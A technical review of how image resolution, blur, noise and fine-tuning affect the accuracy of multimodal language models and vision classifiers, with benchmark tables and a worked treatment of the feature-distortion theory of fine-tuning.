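A multimodal language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder, often CLIP's, turns the image into a sequence of patch vectors. A connector, also called a projector, maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the mapped vectors together with the question and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

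The main difference between models here is what happens to the image before the encoder:

- **Fixed size:** LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same dimensions, as CLIP does.
- **Tiles:** LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2.5 cut a large image into smaller ones, encode each separately and add a thumbnail of the whole.
- **Native size:** Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL keep the image's own dimensions, so a larger image produces more patches. Even these models shrink an image once it exceeds their limit on tokens.

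With 14-pixel patches, a model that reads images at their native size divides a 112×112 image into 64 patches. A model with a fixed 336-pixel input first enlarges the same image, then divides it into 576.

### Res-Bench: the same questions at twelve sizes

*Res-Bench* contains 1,200 questions from 13 existing benchmarks, 200 for each of six skills: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, reasoning about objects, logic, mathematics and reading text. All the source images are more than 1,344 pixels on each side. The researchers discarded questions that both GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-72B could answer without the image, then checked the rest by hand. They reduced each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer edge.

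The table gives accuracy in percent at four of the sizes. "Share kept" is accuracy at 112 pixels divided by accuracy at 1,344. All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

| Model | Image handling | 112 px | 224 px | 448 px | 1,344 px | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | native | 36.2 | 44.5 | 53.2 | 59.9 | 60% |
| Kimi-VL | native | 36.9 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 64% |
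| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | tiles | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 58.5 | 62% |
| InternVL2.5 | tiles | 40.3 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 55.6 | 72% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiles | 42.0 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 78% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | fixed | 33.3 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not stated | 42.0 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | not stated | 42.3 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 75% |

Qwen2.5-VL's low ratio reflects its weaker accuracy on small images as well as its high denominator. LLaVA-OneVision beats it by 5.8 points at 112 pixels and 4.4 at 224, the two are level at 336, and Qwen2.5-VL leads at every larger size. LLaVA-OneVision would therefore be the better choice for very small images. But the ratio alone would be a bad guide to choosing a model, because mPLUG-Owl3 keeps the largest share of its accuracy even though it has the lowest accuracy at every size.

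In the paper, native-size models generally peak higher, while tiled models are more stable. MiniCPM-o is an exception because it uses tiles but its results look much like those of Kimi-VL, a native-size model. The benchmark can't show that image handling causes the difference, because it covers only two native-size models and three tiled ones, and the models also differ in training data and language model.

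The stability measures need some care too. The main one, absolute continuous error (ACE), adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

ACE = Σ |acc(i+1) − acc(i)|.

Dividing ACE by average accuracy gives the relative version, RCE. The paper treats both as measures of volatility, but they also count steady improvement. If accuracy never falls as images get larger, ACE equals the accuracy at 1,344 pixels minus the accuracy at 112. MiniCPM-o's accuracy, for example, rises from 36.3% to 58.5% without a drop, so its ACE is 22.2 points. ACE therefore rates it as more volatile than LLaVA-OneVision (15.9 points), whose accuracy falls several times as images get larger.

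Subtracting the net rise from ACE leaves the part that comes from reversals, which is 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 4.1 for LLaVA-OneVision, 2.2 for Kimi-VL, 1.7 for InternVL2.5 and zero for MiniCPM-o. Native-size and tiled models don't clearly differ on this measure. Most individual reversals are only about one or two points, or 12 to 24 questions, and some could be due to chance.

Image size matters far more for reading text than for coarse perception, such as identifying a scene. The paper's trend lines imply that going from 112 to 1,344 pixels adds about 46 points for reading text and about 2 for coarse perception. Text questions make up a sixth of the total but account for nearly half of MiniCPM-o's overall gain. Qwen2.5-VL's score on extracting key information from documents rises from 0.3% to 76.2% with larger images, and LLaVA-OneVision's rises from 0.8% to 35.7%. Neither model can read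 these documents at 112 pixels, so Qwen2.5-VL's score falls further when images shrink mainly because it reads large ones better.

*Res-Bench* also fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 628 images about spatial reasoning, each at all 12 sizes. Average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%. Accuracy on reasoning about objects, the skill closest to the training task, rose from 45.4% to 60.7%. RCE fell from 0.461 to 0.433, which the paper presents as better robustness. But ACE barely changed (0.224 to 0.220), so most of the improvement in RCE comes from the higher average accuracy. Full fine-tuning did not make this model less stable overall, though the experiment had no comparison model trained only on full-size images.

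### Enlarging an image without adding detail

A model that reads images at their native size gets less detail and fewer patches from a small image. To separate these effects, *Res-Bench* added blank borders to small images, which increases the number of patches without changing the picture. The scores without padding match Qwen2.5-VL's. Padding 224-pixel images to 672 pixels raised accuracy from 44.5% to 45.3%, but padding them to 1,232 lowered it to 43.4%. Padding 448-pixel images to 896 pixels raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.3%, but padding them to 1,344 lowered it to 52.5%. A shortage of patches therefore explains little of the accuracy lost on small images, at least when the extra patches are blank.

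Super-resolution software did better on the smallest images. Enlarging 224-pixel images to 448 raised accuracy by 2.8 points, about a third of the gain from using real 448-pixel images. Accuracy on 448-pixel images enlarged to 896 was 55.8%, only half a point above the result with blank borders. The experiment did not test plain interpolation, so some of the benefit at 224 pixels could come from the enlargement rather than the restored detail.

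*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) tested plain interpolation by enlarging the images for 1,000 questions from five benchmarks by factors of 1.5 to 6. The models were LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and three generations of Qwen. Several became more accurate at 1.5 times the original size before declining, while others declined immediately.

Schild and de Melo also found that blank borders on all sides lowered performance by at most about 10% and barely affected native-size models. Borders along only one dimension lowered it by 5% to 18%, even though they added fewer patches. They attribute the larger loss to unusual proportions, which produce patch positions that were rare in training. If blank patches were the main problem, borders on all sides should have done more harm.

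However, enlarging images can also lower scores. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) lists the most harmful image changes for Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images. At high severity, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9 points from upsampling and 5.9 from downsampling. InternVL3.5-4B lost 8.9 and 5.6 points, respectively. These results give some support to the idea, proposed by Pathak and colleagues for CLIP, that interpolation itself does damage. The small gains at 1.5 times the original size suggest that the damage depends on the model and the amount of enlargement.

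### Image quality and the quality of answers

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether images that look better to people produce better answers. The researchers used software to add noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog to the images of several benchmarks, so the experiment relies on the reasonable assumption that people would prefer the originals.

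The table shows accuracy in percent on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with images, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs.

| Test and model | Clean | Noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| MathVista, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
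| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.2 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| TextVQA, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 63.8 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 51.5 | 55.4 | 62.7 |
| TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.9 | 65.5 | 61.4 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 73.7 |

The "paradox" is that both LLaVA models often did better on degraded MathVista images. LLaVA-1.5 gained 1.1 points on average, and LLaVA-1.6 gained 0.35 on the image questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Xing and colleagues suggest that degradation concentrates the models' attention on the relevant parts of the image. LLaVA-1.5's attention did become more concentrated as the damage increased, but this does not show that the change caused the correct answers.

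A simpler explanation is that these models barely used the images for these questions. LLaVA-1.5 got fewer than a quarter of the MathVista questions right even with clean images, so small changes in either direction mean little. Qwen2.5-VL, by far the strongest of the three on MathVista, lost 4.6 points there on average, and none of its seven scores in the study improved under any of the five kinds of damage.

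On TextVQA, all three models lost accuracy under every kind of damage. Defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 23.7 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 4.1, which left both at about 54%. Blur seems to have removed the fine detail that gave Qwen2.5-VL its advantage. LLaVA-1.5 was no better at reading blurred text, even though its relative robustness was much higher (93% against 70%).

Xing and colleagues also ran restoration software on the damaged images and concluded that it often fails to help. Some of these results look like errors. After restoration, Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0.00 on ScienceQA's image questions for each of the five kinds of damage, although random guesses on a multiple-choice test should sometimes be right. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0 on another test, MMMU, in all five cases. A fault in processing or scoring the answers seems more likely than a visual effect. The TextVQA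 results are more plausible. On that test, restoration raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on motion-blurred images from 61.4% to 70.3% but did not help with defocus blur.

### Blur and compressed models

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* tests whether small models suitable for phones and other devices are less robust to blur. It compares SmolVLM2, which has about 500 million parameters, with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that stores its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. On 100 images for which both models had originally answered correctly, both scored 97% after moderate Gaussian blur.

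This result says little about which model is more robust. The confidence interval for each loss runs from 0 to 7 points, and the two models differ in several ways at once. To separate size from precision, the paper added two 16-bit models:

| Model | Precision | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16-bit | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16-bit | 97% | 97% |
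| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit | 100% | 97% |

Both versions of the model in the last two rows get 97% of the blurred images right, although the paper takes these rows as a sign that 4-bit storage makes the model more sensitive to blur. The versions differ only on the clean images, where the 4-bit version scores 100% because the researchers chose images it had answered correctly. A fair comparison would use images chosen without looking at either version's answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's apparent advantage over the 3-billion one is also only four images.

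### Models released in 2026

Most recent tests of newer models concern small objects in large images, not blur or noise, but they are still relevant to input resolution. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) tested several models on finding symbols in 34 drawings. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.62 with the whole image, 0.51 in its high-resolution mode and 0.67 with the drawing split into tiles. Gemma 4 31B improved from 0.31 to 0.75 with tiles. More input pixels therefore did not always improve the result, although with so few drawings, GPT-5.4's lower score in high-resolution mode could be partly chance.

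*Know When to Zoom* (2026) found similar benefits on real photographs. Tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 14.5 points for four models from the Claude and Gemini families. Some of the gain came from avoiding the shrinking of large photographs by a service. But tiles still added 12.2 points for Claude Haiku and 5.3 for Claude Sonnet on the 304 of 601 questions for which Claude received the photograph at full size. These models evidently missed details even when the pixels were available.

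*RP-OPSD* (2026) contains the closest test of low source resolution on a 2026 model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on half-resolution images, using a copy of the model that received the original images as its teacher. Average accuracy on five benchmarks at half resolution rose from 71.5% to 77.5%, and accuracy at full resolution also improved. Further training again helped with poor images, but halving the resolution is mild compared with the 16-pixel images in LR0.FM.

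### Visual features during multimodal training

Building a multimodal model can be seen as fine-tuning, because it means training a pre-trained encoder, a language model or both on a new task. The objective is to predict the next word of the answer, so training rewards visual information only when it helps with the text.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined how visual features change as they pass through the language model. At each layer, they averaged the patch vectors and trained a linear classifier on the result to recognise bird species or ImageNet objects. In several models, accuracy was clearly lower in the middle layers than where the features enter the language model.

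They then measured how well the patches distinguish objects, using the ratio

semantic contrast = similarity of patches within one object / similarity of patches from different objects.

Both similarities increased towards the middle layers, but the similarity between different objects increased faster, so the ratio fell. The boundaries between objects became less distinct.

The drop from the first layer to the middle differs somewhat from the damage that fine-tuning can do to an image classifier, because it compares two places in one network, and the language model had no visual ability to lose before multimodal training. In some of the tested setups, the encoder's weights were also frozen, so its features could not deteriorate. Checkpoints saved during training provide better evidence. As accuracy on visual questions improved, the linear classifiers became less accurate, which suggests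 that training itself makes the visual information harder to extract with a linear classifier. The information could still be there in a form that such a classifier can't use.

To test whether losing visual structure matters, Wang, Wang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the middle layers closer to the original visual features. With a frozen CLIP encoder and the Vicuna language model, scores rose on all nine benchmarks, by 4.3 points on one and by less than 2.5 on the other accuracy tests. With the same encoder and Qwen2.5, three of the nine scores fell slightly. Preserving the features can help, but usually only a little. The main experiments include no blurred, noisy or low-resolution images, so they do not show whether losing visual structure makes the models less robust.

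Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured robustness at different stages within the models, but not before and after training. They compared linear classifiers on the encoder's and connector's features with the models' written answers, using photographs of common objects degraded by noise, blur and snow. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model and images | Encoder | Connector | Written answer |
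|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 96.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, corrupted | 90.8 | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, clean | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, corrupted | 89.7 | 88.2 | 87.3 |

The written answers lost the fewest points and the connector's features lost the most, but the answers were the least accurate on corrupted images. Chandhok and colleagues warn that the answers may appear robust only because less visual information reaches them. Their results for dog breeds support this. A classifier on LLaVA-1.5's encoder features identified 91.9% of the breeds correctly, while the model's written answers were right 19.9% of the time.

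*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) compared linear classifiers with question answering under increasing blur, and which of the two lost more points varied between tests. In one test, strong blur lowered InternVL3's score by 29.4 points with the linear classifier and by 5.7 in question answering. In another, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 7.0 points with the classifier and by 14.0 in question answering.

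## Theory of how fine-tuning damages pre-trained features

Feature distortion is the best-developed explanation of why fine-tuning can hurt accuracy on unfamiliar images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford, proves that in a simple linear network, fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves other features unchanged, although the same final classifier has to work with both. The theorem concerns test inputs with components that the training data lacked. Noise adds such components to an image, but blur mostly removes components, so the theorem has little bearing on blurred or shrunken images. Few tests have used corrupted images, and most of those show little harm that distortion would explain.

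### A linear network with good features

The network in the proof computes

f(x) = vᵀBx.

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v, which plays the part of the final classifier, combines the features into one number. The true label has the same form, y = v*ᵀB*x, and training reduces the squared difference between f(x) and y. The proof makes four assumptions:

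- The pre-trained features B₀ are good, meaning that they lie within a small distance ε of the ideal features B*, up to a rotation.
- The head starts at zero or at random values, as it usually does when a task has new classes.
- The training inputs occupy only m of the d possible directions. As typical sizes, Kumar and colleagues suggest 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 directions in the training data and 100 features.
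- The shifted test inputs have components in all d directions.

Linear probing keeps B₀ and trains only v. Fine-tuning trains v and B together, which the proof idealises as gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs and Y holds their labels, the gradient of the training error with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient does not change Bu, and the features for u keep their pre-trained values however long training lasts. The features for directions in the training data do change, and the head adapts to the changed features. At test time, the same head is also applied to the unchanged features for u.

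### The smallest case

A network with two inputs and one feature is enough to show the damage. Suppose the true label is x₁ + x₂ and the network predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b is the feature and v is the head. The pre-trained feature b = (1, 1) is already perfect, so only v has to change, from its starting value of 0.1 to 1. The only training input is (1, 0), with label 1.

Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the network correct for every input. Fine-tuning can raise b₁ as well. With e = 1 − vb₁ for the remaining error, the weights change at the rates

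dv/dt = 2eb₁, db₁/dt = 2ev, db₂/dt = 0.

Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same result, so v² − b₁² stays constant during training. It starts at 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and putting b₁ = 1/v into the conserved quantity gives

v⁴ + 0.99v² − 1 = 0.

The solution is v ≈ 0.788 and b₁ ≈ 1.269, while b₂ is still 1. The network fits the training input exactly, but for the unseen input (0, 1) it predicts 0.788 instead of 1. Stopping early would not have helped, because the prediction for (0, 1) equals v, which rises from 0.1 to 0.788 during training.

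The starting value of the head determines the size of the error:

| Head at the start | Head at the end | b₁ at the end | Error on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.788 | 1.269 | −0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1.201 | −0.168 |
| 0.9 | 0.954 | 1.049 | −0.046 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.817 | 0.550 | +0.817 |

Kumar and colleagues proposed linear probing followed by fine-tuning as a remedy because fine-tuning does not change the pre-trained features if the head starts with the right weights.

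### The theorem

For the general case, let L be the mean squared error on the shifted inputs and w* = B*ᵀv* the weights of the true function. The theorem states that at every moment of fine-tuning

√L ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

σ_min(Σ) is the average squared size of the shifted inputs along the direction where they are weakest. If the inputs have no component in some direction, σ_min(Σ) is zero and so is the bound. The angle θ is the largest angle between the directions that the features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. The head's initial error φ is defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|, where v₀ is the initial head.

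The proof uses the same conserved quantity as the small case. Fine-tuning does not change the features in unseen directions, so the head must come close to v* to predict correctly there. But the head cannot move far unless the features of the training data also change, and a head close to v* would then make wrong predictions on that data. Fine-tuning therefore makes errors either on the training data or in the unseen directions.

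With perfect features, linear probing has no error on shifted inputs as long as the training data cover every feature. As the pre-trained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of its error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. On inputs like the training data, fine-tuning has the lower error whenever the features are slightly wrong, because it can correct them and linear probing can't. If the features are poor (large ε), the theorem's bound is negative and rules nothing out.

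### Measured results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten natural shifts. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16 for the ImageNet tests and ResNet-50 networks for the rest. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, paintings, clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | −24.2 |
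| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | −18.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | −17.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | −5.9 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | −4.6 |
| Living-17 (animals) | other kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | −4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | −2.7 |
| Entity-30 (objects and animals) | other kinds of the same things | 60.7 | 63.2 | −2.5 |
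| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | +9.6 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | −6.9 |

On test images from the same sources as the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. Fine-tuning also scored higher on the two shifted sets that copy the original collection procedure most closely, where the theorem gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to do harm.

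The average loss of 6.9 points comes largely from the first three rows, and the median is 4.5. In the DomainNet row, fine-tuning was worse even on ordinary sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so the shift doesn't explain all of that row's loss. The small number of sketches, about 20,000, may be one reason. The training recipe also matters. On ImageNet-R, Kim and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 scored 11.6 points higher than the same CLIP architecture in this table.

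When the researchers replaced the pre-trained network for Living-17 with a weaker one, fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted images by 71% to 66%, as expected if the theory's prediction depends on good pre-trained features. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on shifted images raised fine-tuning's average only to 61.3%, below linear probing's 67.1%, and early stopping also fails in the small case.

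The evidence on feature movement is weaker. The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of shifted images less than those of ordinary ones, and this was true of four of the five data sets the researchers checked. But the difference could be small. On Living-17, one of the four, the average movement was 0.0167 for shifted images and 0.0188 for ordinary ones, only 11% less. In the theorem, features in directions absent from the training data do not move at all. Real shifted images evidently share most of their directions with the training data, so the theorem describes an extreme version of what happens to them.

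### Extensions and rival results

The linear model has a single output and uses squared error, whereas image classifiers choose among many classes. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) derives a formula for how an image's features move when a classifier is fine-tuned. The formula adds up a term for each training step. Each term multiplies the head's error on the training images by the head's weights and by a measure of how strongly the network links those images to the image whose features are being tracked. An image with no link to the training images keeps its old features, like the perpendicular direction in the linear model. The formula assumes that these links barely change during training, which is more realistic for brief fine-tuning than for long runs.

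*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) uses a similar approximation and finds that linear probing reduces how much features change during fine-tuning, both by making the initial predictions accurate and by enlarging the head's weights. The larger weights plausibly help because they turn a small change in the features into a large change in the class scores.

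Neither approximation covers a network that has to learn a new feature during fine-tuning. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a nonlinear network that already has m correct features and needs one more. In their analysis, the head adjusts almost instantly while the features change slowly. The network then learns the new feature and keeps the old ones, and the number of examples it needs grows with the input dimension d but does not depend on m. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. The proof requires the features to be perpendicular and d to be at least on the order of m².

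The small case shows why a higher learning rate for the head helps. If v learns ten times as fast as b, the conserved quantity becomes v²/10 − b₁², and training ends at v ≈ 0.958. The error on (0, 1) falls from 0.212 to 0.042. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that a tenfold learning rate for the head raised fine-tuning's accuracy on shifted images from 77.7% to 80.4%, closing about 60% of the gap to linear probing.

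Boursier and Flammarion also simulated a network with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. Ordinary full fine-tuning damaged the old features from the start and overfitted, although the training and test inputs came from the same distribution. Linear probing beforehand only delayed the damage. The random inputs covered all 500 dimensions, so there were no unseen directions, but the hidden layer had 10,500 weights, far more than 4,000 examples can determine. Distortion can therefore occur under milder conditions than the 2022 theorem requires.

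Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, object that earlier theories mostly cover linear networks with one output or networks whose features hardly change. They instead analysed a simplified network in which each input coordinate has its own weights in both layers. In this model, whether fine-tuning reuses the old features, refines them or ignores them depends on the size of the weights before pre-training. Small initial weights in the early layers allow both reuse and refinement. The model lacks the shared head that carries damage from seen to unseen directions in the 2022 analysis, so it complements that analysis rather than refuting it. It is also of little use to someone adapting a released network, because they cannot choose the initial weights.

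*FACT* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label for fine-tuning, still uses the original gradient calculation to explain why full fine-tuning is risky. But *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* found the reverse of the ranking this calculation implies, perhaps because the pre-trained features were too poor for domains such as infographics. If so, the theorem would not apply.

The theory also fails to explain why CLIP models collapsed under stochastic gradient descent in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, even when they started with a working zero-shot classifier, which should have protected them. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, and the steps in those runs were probably too large for it to apply. The conservation law does not hold for AdamW either, which did far less damage. If every weight that receives a gradient moves by the same amount, which is roughly how AdamW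 behaves at first, the small case ends at v ≈ 0.647. This is worse than the result with plain gradient descent, so AdamW's advantage for CLIP must have another cause.

### Unseen directions in noisy and blurred images

Kumar and colleagues did not test noise or blur, so applying their theorem to degraded images requires a separate argument. Neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph usually have similar values. Random noise changes each pixel independently, which adds fine-grained patterns that clean photographs barely contain. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction and the training data have no component in some directions, then σ_min(Σ) = σ², and the lower bound on the error grows in proportion to σ.

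Blur has the opposite effect. A blurred image is a weighted average of slightly shifted copies of the original. If the training set includes such copies, as random cropping more or less ensures, the blurred image loses fine detail but stays within the directions that the training data already occupy, apart from effects at the borders. Blurring cannot increase the number of directions that a set of images occupies, so if the clean images left any direction empty, σ_min(Σ) is zero and the bound disappears. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again by smooth interpolation averages pixels in a similar way, so the same should hold approximately for the tests in LR0.FM.

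Even for noise, raw pixels may have no truly unseen directions. A 224×224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and ImageNet has more than eight times as many training images, enough to occupy every direction. Clean images may vary so little in some directions that training changes the features slowly along them.

The second, more serious complication is that the correct label in the theorem depends on the new component of the input, as when x₂ counts towards the label x₁ + x₂, whereas noise does not change what a photograph shows. Suppose that noise of size δ turns the training input (1, 0) into (1, δ), and the correct answer is still 1. The linear probe predicts 1 + δ and the fine-tuned network predicts 1 + 0.788δ, so distortion has made the network less sensitive to noise. If the head had started at 2, the fine-tuned network would predict 1 + 1.817δ and be more sensitive than the linear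 probe. For a blur that halves x₁, all three networks predict 0.5. Distortion can therefore help or hurt on noisy images, and in this example it makes no difference on blurred ones.

The argument leads to the testable prediction that any disadvantage of full fine-tuning compared with linear probing should appear on noise before it appears on blur. The prediction may not hold, because deep networks are not linear and a blurred image could still produce unfamiliar patterns in a later layer.

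### Tests on corrupted images

Results from Hwang and colleagues allow a rough test. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on small datasets and measured its accuracy on each corruption in ImageNet-C. The table averages these accuracies over the three kinds of noise and the four kinds of blur.

| Further training | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 38.3 |
| ImageNet-V2, full fine-tuning | 39.0 | 38.3 |
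| ImageNet-V2, linear probing | 40.0 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet-A, full fine-tuning | 41.7 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet-A, linear probing | 43.7 | 34.8 |

On both training sets, full fine-tuning did one to two points worse than linear probing on noise and about two points better on blur. This is the pattern the argument predicts, but the differences are small and come from a single network.

Larger losses followed a different pattern, with accuracy falling more on blur than on noise. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on noise and 3.0 on blur. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-Drawing, it fell by 18 points on noise and 34 on blur, and accuracy under defocus blur dropped from 41% to 2%. ObjectNet was an exception, with a larger loss on noise. Unseen directions do not explain the heavy losses on blur well. The network may instead have learned to rely on the sharp lines in the drawings,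 which blur removes.

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) compared the two methods on natural shifts and on the 15 standard corruptions. All figures are percentages.

| Training set and method | Clean | Natural shift | Corrupted | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear probing | 91.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
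| CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | 95.4 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
| Living-17, linear probing | 95.2 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Living-17, full fine-tuning | 95.2 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| DomainNet, linear probing | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.2 | 67.5 |
| DomainNet, full fine-tuning | 76.1 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 68.1 |

Living-17 is the most informative case because full fine-tuning and linear probing had the same clean accuracy. Full fine-tuning was 9.5 points less accurate than linear probing on unfamiliar kinds of animals, but no less accurate on corrupted images. On DomainNet, it was less accurate on corrupted images, but only in proportion to its lower clean accuracy. These results are averages, so full fine-tuning could still be less accurate on noisy images.

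On a second set of ten corruptions, chosen to look different from the standard ones, full fine-tuning on DomainNet scored 27.4% and linear probing scored 60.2%, a far larger gap than clean accuracy can explain. Linear probing led by only 2.1 points on Living-17, and fine-tuning led by 10 points on CIFAR-10. Some unusual corruptions may therefore cause the kind of harm the theory describes, at least in a network that fine-tuning has already weakened.

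Trivedi and colleagues conclude that limiting distortion is not enough to make a model robust. On CIFAR-10, linear probing followed by fine-tuning scored 69.2% on the standard corruptions, five points lower than full fine-tuning alone. They suggest that networks also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on simple cues such as textures and backgrounds instead of more complex ones that would be more robust. A classifier can still rely on the simplest pre-trained features when fine-tuning leaves them all intact.

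*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the reverse experiment. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 on 10,000 images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at three strengths each, and tested it on clean photographs. Clean photographs contain fine detail that the blurred training images lacked and that can matter for the label, so testing the blur-trained networks on them fits the theorem's assumptions better than the usual test on degraded images. Yet accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. But the network already had a good ImageNet classifier, and the theorem predicts little distortion when the head starts close to the right answer. A stricter test would give the network a new, random head before training it on blurred images.

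## Measurements inside the networks

Trivedi and colleagues suspected that networks rely too much on simple cues such as texture. Shape bias measures how much a network favors shape over texture. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowers its shape bias, and fine-tuning with a larger input lowers it further. Shape bias is the only measurement that links the two adaptations to a common cause. It is less clear that a lower shape bias leads to errors on degraded images. Other researchers have measured how low resolution, noise and blur change a network's features, but they did not compare the same network before and after fine-tuning.

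### Pictures with conflicting cues

The test for shape bias uses style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. The result might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. If the network answers "cat", that counts as a shape decision, and "elephant" counts as a texture decision. All other answers are wrong and drop out of the score:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

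Suppose a network makes 40 shape decisions and 30 texture decisions on 100 pictures and gets the other 30 wrong. Its shape bias is 40/70, or 0.57. If further training taught it to name the texture in those 30 pictures, its shape bias would fall to 0.40, although it would still make 40 shape decisions. A lower shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become worse at recognising shapes or better at recognising textures.

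Stylized-ImageNet, a companion test, avoids this ambiguity. It uses style transfer to replace the textures in photographs while leaving the shapes largely intact. The score is plain accuracy, so a network that scores lower on this test after a change has become worse at recognising objects without their usual texture.

### CLIP after fine-tuning and with larger inputs

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, studied 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 ImageNet models trained without captions. Zero-shot CLIP had the strongest shape bias of these groups, whether its image encoder was a transformer or a convolutional network. Fine-tuning reduced it to about the level of other models with large pre-training sets. For two sizes of CLIP, the researchers also compared several ways of adapting the network to ImageNet:

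| Version of CLIP | Shape bias, ViT-B/32 | Shape bias, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| CoOp | 0.549 | 0.472 |
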